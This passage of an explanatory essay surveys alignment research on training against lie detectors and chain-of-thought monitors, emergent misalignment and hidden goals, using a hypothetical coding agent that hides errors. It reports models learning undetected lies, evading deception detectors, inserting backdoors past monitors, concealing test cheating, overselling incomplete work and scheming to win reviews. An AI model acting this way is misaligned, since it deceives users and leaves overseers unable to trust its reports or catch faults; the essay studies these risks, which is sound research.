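| Better recipes, so that only 1% of candidates hide errors | 7.7% |

Removing one bit of selection helps here, but a better measure or better candidates help more, although the comparison depends on the size of each change. A company that trained only one candidate would also get down to 10 per cent but lose all the benefit of choosing. The calculation leaves out the kind of selection. Training on bug reports could create the habit in a model that lacked it, and no simple formula gives the probability of that.

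### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether using a lie detector in training makes a model honest or teaches it to lie undetected. The experiments varied three of the four factors in a single setting.

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is no. They trained a lie detector on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The detector was a simple classifier that read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth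 about 73 per cent of the time if the detector missed it, but seldom if the detector caught it. A model could therefore always do best by telling lies that the detector missed.

The first comparison varied how many lies the detector caught, which changed what the labels favoured. It used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a separate reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, 8 per cent of the trained model's answers were lies, and when it caught 57 per cent, 93 per cent of the answers were lies. Most of this increase happened abruptly, once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies.

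The amount of pressure mattered too, but mainly when the detector was poor. GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a larger penalty means the same labels change the model less. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, a small penalty led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of answers, and the share of lies fell towards zero as the penalty grew. With a detector that caught about 91 per cent, the penalty made much less difference. The better detector was the same classifier with a lower threshold for flagging an answer. It wrongly flagged about one honest answer in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, and accepting this modest increase in false alarms removed most of the need for weak pressure.

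That penalty keeps a model close to its starting point. Cundy and Gleave mostly used a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to be honest, so staying close to the starting model meant staying honest. The same penalty would presumably preserve a habit of lying in a model that started with one. They didn't test this, though they warn that results may differ for other starting models.

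To compare kinds of training, Cundy and Gleave also used the same labels with DPO, which learns from stored pairs of answers and never has the model try out its own. With realistic detectors, DPO models lied in fewer than a quarter of their answers, even with some detectors poor enough to make GRPO models lie nearly all the time. As the detector got worse, DPO models lied gradually more often, roughly as expected if they were copying how often the labels favoured lies. Cundy and Gleave think the GRPO models could learn to fool the detector because they got direct feedback on which of their own attempts succeeded.

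The number of bits in the labels can't explain this difference, because both methods had the same labels. GRPO seems to get more optimization out of each label, so a company can't judge its risk by counting the bits that people supply. The same bits have much more effect when a system can make new attempts against them. In this respect, a developer who picks among eight finished models is closer to DPO, while a nightly loop whose agents keep producing variants to beat a score is closer to GRPO, even if a person set the score.

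The study is small. It covers one dataset, counts only direct contradictions of the given facts as deception, and uses a formula in place of human labellers. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across models of one, three and eight billion parameters. They expect lie detectors to work better on larger models, but they also expect larger models to learn from fewer successful lies. They doubt that developers of the most advanced reasoning models, who have been reducing the penalty for moving away from the original model, would accept a large one.

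### Monitors for coding agents

The 2026 forum essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a second FAR study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which is closer to the coding company's problem. The researchers trained models on programming tasks where the models naturally learned to cheat by writing the expected test answers into their programs. Training also penalised the models whenever they triggered a deception detector built from examples in other fields.

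Some models learned to evade the detector. Either their activations changed so that the detector no longer responded, or they wrote justifications that made the cheating look legitimate. Training produced honest models when the penalties for detected deception and for moving away from the original model were both large enough. This agrees with Cundy and Gleave's result, but it also counts against the view that less pressure is always safer. Honesty required weak pressure overall but strong pressure against deception, so the direction of the pressure mattered as well as its strength.

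The essay also describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When training penalised detection by both monitors, the model couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate without being caught. Adding the second monitor increased the total pressure on the model but reduced successful evasion, because tricks that worked on one monitor tended to fail on the other.

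OpenAI had earlier trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning, and the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Josh Levy pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately hidden the model's actions from the monitor to study pressure on the reasoning alone, so the model only had to change what it wrote about the cheating. He thought a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions might have made honest work the easier option. If he is right, the result is evidence about the danger of training against monitors that can't see a model's actions, more than about training against monitors in general. A coding company that judges its agent by bug reports is in a similar position, because the agent can change what gets reported by hiding an error without fixing the crash.

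### Rewards that conflict

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann et al., 2026), whose abstract the forum essay quotes, offers a rule for predicting when such training will backfire. It concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Before any training, Kaufmann and colleagues split the reward into a part that depends on the final answer and a part that depends on the reasoning, then classify how the two parts relate.

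The coding agent's final answer might be rewarded for leading to fewer bug reports. A reward for writing its reasoning in plain English would be "orthogonal" to that reward, because plain English doesn't affect the number of bug reports. A reward for working out the cause of each bug would be aligned with it. A penalty for mentioning any plan to hide an error would conflict with it, because hiding errors reduces bug reports, and the agent would get the most reward by hiding them without mentioning the plan.

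Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would make a model's reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour, that unrelated rewards would make no difference, and that aligned rewards would help. They trained language models in a range of settings and report that conflicting rewards did make the reasoning harder to monitor. They also found conflicting rewards difficult to optimize, which may give developers some warning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly traces a loss of monitorability to rewards that don't match what developers want.

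The same penalty on the same reasoning can be harmless or harmful, depending on which behavior the other part of the reward reinforces. This is the best support for the view that what people select for matters most. It also means a developer can't tell whether a rule about reasoning is safe by looking at that rule alone.

The two FAR studies and Kaufmann and colleagues' work all used gradient training, so they bear on human selection only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close in one respect, because a quarterly review can contain the same conflict. Developers may reject any candidate whose reasoning mentions hiding errors, then keep the remaining candidate with the fewest bug reports, which rewards hiding errors.

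Discarding candidates has different consequences, though, because it can't teach a model to leave error-hiding out of its reasoning. Suppose again that 10 per cent of candidates hide errors, and that one in ten of those does so without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers who choose on bug reports alone pick an error-hider 57 per cent of the time. If they first reject every candidate that mentions hiding errors, this falls to 7.7 per cent, the chance that at least one of the eight candidates hides errors without mentioning it. Gradient training on the same two rules could turn a model that mentions hiding errors into one that hides them without mentioning it.

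So a conflict that would be dangerous in training may still be a useful filter in a single review. The advantage shrinks if the company builds each quarter's candidates from the previous quarter's winner. Any tendency to keep quiet then carries over, and after enough quarters the filter has much the same effect as training.

### Small updates that switch on existing behaviour

Weak selection is most worrying where a model already contains the harmful behaviour and needs only slight pressure to show it. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned well-behaved models, training them further on a small dataset of programs with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 such examples are enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this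 *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control that kept the amount and kind of training nearly the same but presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that training on secure code didn't cause it either. The security-course framing changed the apparent intention behind the flawed code. A model that writes a security hole for someone who didn't ask for one is doing something hostile, and training on such examples seems to have strengthened hostility in general.

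There is some evidence that this hostility was in the models beforehand. The study of the persona subspace found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a small set of directions in a model's activations that carry broad misalignment. These directions were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. Spreading the same total amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. If the amount of pressure were what mattered, spreading the data out should have made little difference or weakened the effect.

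*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such figures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Different data also lead to different faults. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an objection by Minder and colleagues, who think training on only narrow data is a poor stand-in for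 how companies train models and recommend mixing in ordinary data.

Six thousand programs also contain far more than 36 bits, so these experiments don't show that a dozen quarterly choices could have the same effect. They do show how a choice can have effects that nobody chose. Suppose one of the company's eight recipes includes a batch of code that quietly suppresses errors. The resulting model has fewer bug reports and is selected in the review, but it may also be less honest with customers, which the review didn't measure. The amplification bound still limits how likely this wider dishonesty is, but not how much of the model's behaviour it affects.

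Later training may not fully remove the fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The extra training greatly reduced misalignment on standard tests, but the models still sometimes gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original insecure code. A coding agent works mostly on prompts that resemble code, so it might pass a general test of honesty and still show the fault when customers use it.

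Morris and colleagues' work on very small updates bears more directly on how few bits are enough. Adjusting thirteen numbers raised the average score of a model with about seven billion parameters across six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of the gain from training all the parameters. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit, so an update of the same size may have more effect as models grow.

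Their experiments also support the idea that feedback on results carries little information, but that the information is relevant to the task. When only thirteen numbers in the model were trained, imitating worked answers brought it to 83 per cent on a set of school problems, while rewards brought it to 91 per cent. A few bits about results may therefore change a model more efficiently than many bits of other kinds, which would weaken the case for relying on low bandwidth for safety.

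However, a small update can take a lot of selection to find. For the six-test average, Morris and colleagues made three passes through about 8,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass, so they used roughly 200,000 graded attempts to find good values for thirteen numbers. Someone choosing among ready-made models would find those values quickly only if the recipes already produced something similar fairly often. The result also covers only mathematics, and Llama models responded much less than the Qwen models that gave the best figures.

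Rare feedback might also be enough to change a model's behaviour if it always pushes the same way. OpenAI accidentally let a grader see the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for its model GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of those attempts and got a lower score. Only about 1.5 attempts in 100,000 would carry the penalty, but the model might still learn never to mention such goals, while its reasoning stayed otherwise as readable as before. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely. The case still illustrates why an average over all of training is a poor guide, since a few examples can supply nearly all of the pressure on one rare behaviour.

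### Goals that no amount of selection removes

Byrnes's argument about process supervision supports the view that an AI's existing goals matter most. Process supervision stops training from rewarding an AI for gaining power, but he thinks it does little about an AI that already has a goal about the future and is waiting for a chance to pursue it.

In ordinary conditions, approval training strengthens an AI's concern for how a project turns out. Auditors care about the outcome too, so this concern helps the AI propose steps they like. Byrnes accepts that training would remove such a goal whenever the AI gave up approval now for later gains, since doing so would lower its score. But the AI doesn't face that trade-off until its goal conflicts with getting the auditors' approval. A capable AI could do irreversible harm the first time this happens, before any correction reached it.

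He also expects learning to be "finders keepers": when several goals explain past rewards equally well, the first one the system learns tends to stick. The coding agent might learn the goal of making customers' software work, or the goal of having developers find nothing wrong. Both goals lead to careful work as long as developers check thoroughly. A quarterly review can't distinguish between them unless some candidate has met a case where they lead to different behaviour. Without such a case, increasing the selection from three bits to three thousand wouldn't help.

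This argument depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes has in mind systems that learn mainly by pursuing rewards and planning ahead. He is more hopeful about systems that learn almost entirely by imitating human text, though he doubts they will become powerful enough to transform the world.

The case for low bandwidth is weaker still for a model that can work out from its training text how companies test and select AI systems. A few choices among ready-made models can't build an elaborate scheme, but this model can design one itself. It doesn't need rewards for earlier attempts, or any information from the selection process about what the developers want to see.

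How much the strength of selection matters depends on whether scheming helps a model win the review. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates have a hidden goal and will do whatever wins the review. If they always win, a random pick has a 1 per cent chance of being such a model, the best of eight has a 7.7 per cent chance, and the best of 64 has a 47 per cent chance. If they only do as well as honest models, the chance stays at 1 per cent however many candidates the company compares. If all the candidates inherit the goal from a shared pretrained model, the chance is 100 per cent however many there are.

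Nobody knows which of these cases is most realistic. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic whom the forum essay quotes, gave rough estimates in early 2024 for three routes to catastrophe. He put 5 to 10 per cent on misalignment arising from larger pretrained models alone, 10 to 15 per cent on reinforcement learning selecting a misaligned persona, and 20 to 25 per cent on large amounts of outcome-based training on long tasks producing misaligned agents. Two years later he thought the first risk had fallen and the others had changed little. On these estimates, training pressure is a bigger worry than the goals a model has before that training. Hubinger specified "sufficient quantities" of outcome-based training, so he evidently thinks the amount matters.

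For milder faults, the starting point already looks poor. The essay's author considers current models mostly aligned, but quotes Ryan Greenblatt's list of their shortcomings, which includes overselling incomplete work, downplaying problems and making failures less obvious. The last is close to the coding agent's habit of hiding errors. If ordinary training already makes it common, limiting the review to three bits will give little protection against it.

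Limiting how strongly results can change a model also limits how strongly they can correct it when its goals are drifting. In an exchange about AIs that keep learning after release, Byrnes considered using a fixed judge to keep such a system well behaved. If training pushes hard towards the judge's approval, he expects the system to find a way to fool the judge. If it pushes gently, he expects the system to drift too far from good behaviour for gentle corrections to bring it back. The essay's author replies that regular training against several strong and dissimilar judges could keep the drift within bounds, though neither of them has tested this.

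### Ordering feedback by speed and cause

The forum essay proposes ordering feedback by where it falls in the chain from a model's internal computation to its effects on the world. A detector that reads activations responds to a small part of the computation behind a single word. A chain-of-thought monitor works on a longer timescale, a judge of the final answer on a longer one still, and a check on months of real operation on the longest. Bronson Schoen, a commenter on related work, describes the same order as a causal sequence in which activations produce the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer.

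If training penalises bad answers, developers can still check the model's reasoning and activations to see whether it has become honest or has only learned to look good. Penalising suspicious activations leaves them nothing further upstream to check. On this view, a quarterly review of customer results puts little direct pressure on the evidence developers need to explain a result, because it acts slowly and on outcomes downstream of that evidence. This advantage doesn't depend on how many bits of information the review provides.

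The company can easily lose this advantage. If its developers inspect every candidate's reasoning and keep only the candidates whose reasoning reads well, they are selecting on upstream evidence too. At three bits of selection a quarter, this probably does little damage at first, but the reasoning becomes a less reliable check as more of each winner's ancestors have passed the same inspection.

The essay doesn't conclude that developers should never train on upstream evidence. Training on several dissimilar detectors at once might make honest behaviour the easiest thing to learn, as the Anthropic experiment suggests. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues more generally that all training relies on imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. He sees no reason in principle to accept stand-ins based on final answers but forbid those based on activations.

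Nanda worries about how often developers update a detector. If they train against a detector that never changes, they can probably build a new one afterwards that still works, but if they rebuild it every hundred training steps, they may end up with a model that no such detector can read. Slowness helps here because keeping a test fixed through a whole training run leaves other ways of testing the model intact, while updating it to keep pace with the model may leave none that work.

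Schoen objects that the burden of proof falls on the wrong side. A company that trains against a detector and stops seeing misbehaviour has learned nothing unless it has another detector that training didn't affect. He expects companies to adopt any technique that helps their products until someone shows that it hides misbehaviour, and he thinks this has already happened with chains of thought. Nanda replied that activations are a broad category, so if one kind of detector stops working, others may still work. He didn't want untested assumptions to rule out a promising area of research.

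Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the essay also quotes, objects to mixing feedback from different points in the chain. He thinks that rewarding only good reasoning is fairly safe but uncompetitive, and that rewarding only results produces a lot of cheating, which is visible in the reasoning. He would accept either method alone but warns that "they should not be mixed", because a model under both pressures learns to cheat and to hide it. The coding company mixes them by design, with approval in the inner loop and results in the outer one. It would have to argue that results arrive too rarely to teach concealment, which is plausible for three bits a quarter but not for a nightly loop.

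Commenters on the essay urged its author to keep at least one kind of evidence out of training, and one suggested the chain of thought. The author partly agreed, but doubted that models would reason well in high-stakes situations without training on anything similar, and added that parents rarely avoid teaching a child something just to keep it as a test. However, parents also know their children from years of behaviour that nobody was grading, which weakens the comparison.

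This disagreement depends on how often different detectors fail on the same models, which is hard to know in advance. One commenter proposed measuring this by training a model against one detector and seeing how much worse the others became at catching the remaining misbehaviour. The same experiment could compare kinds of selection. Researchers would train one group of models against the chosen detector and, in another group, only discard the models that failed it, with both groups ending up at the same pass rate. If the other detectors kept working on the filtered group but failed on the trained group, the kind of selection would matter more than the amount.
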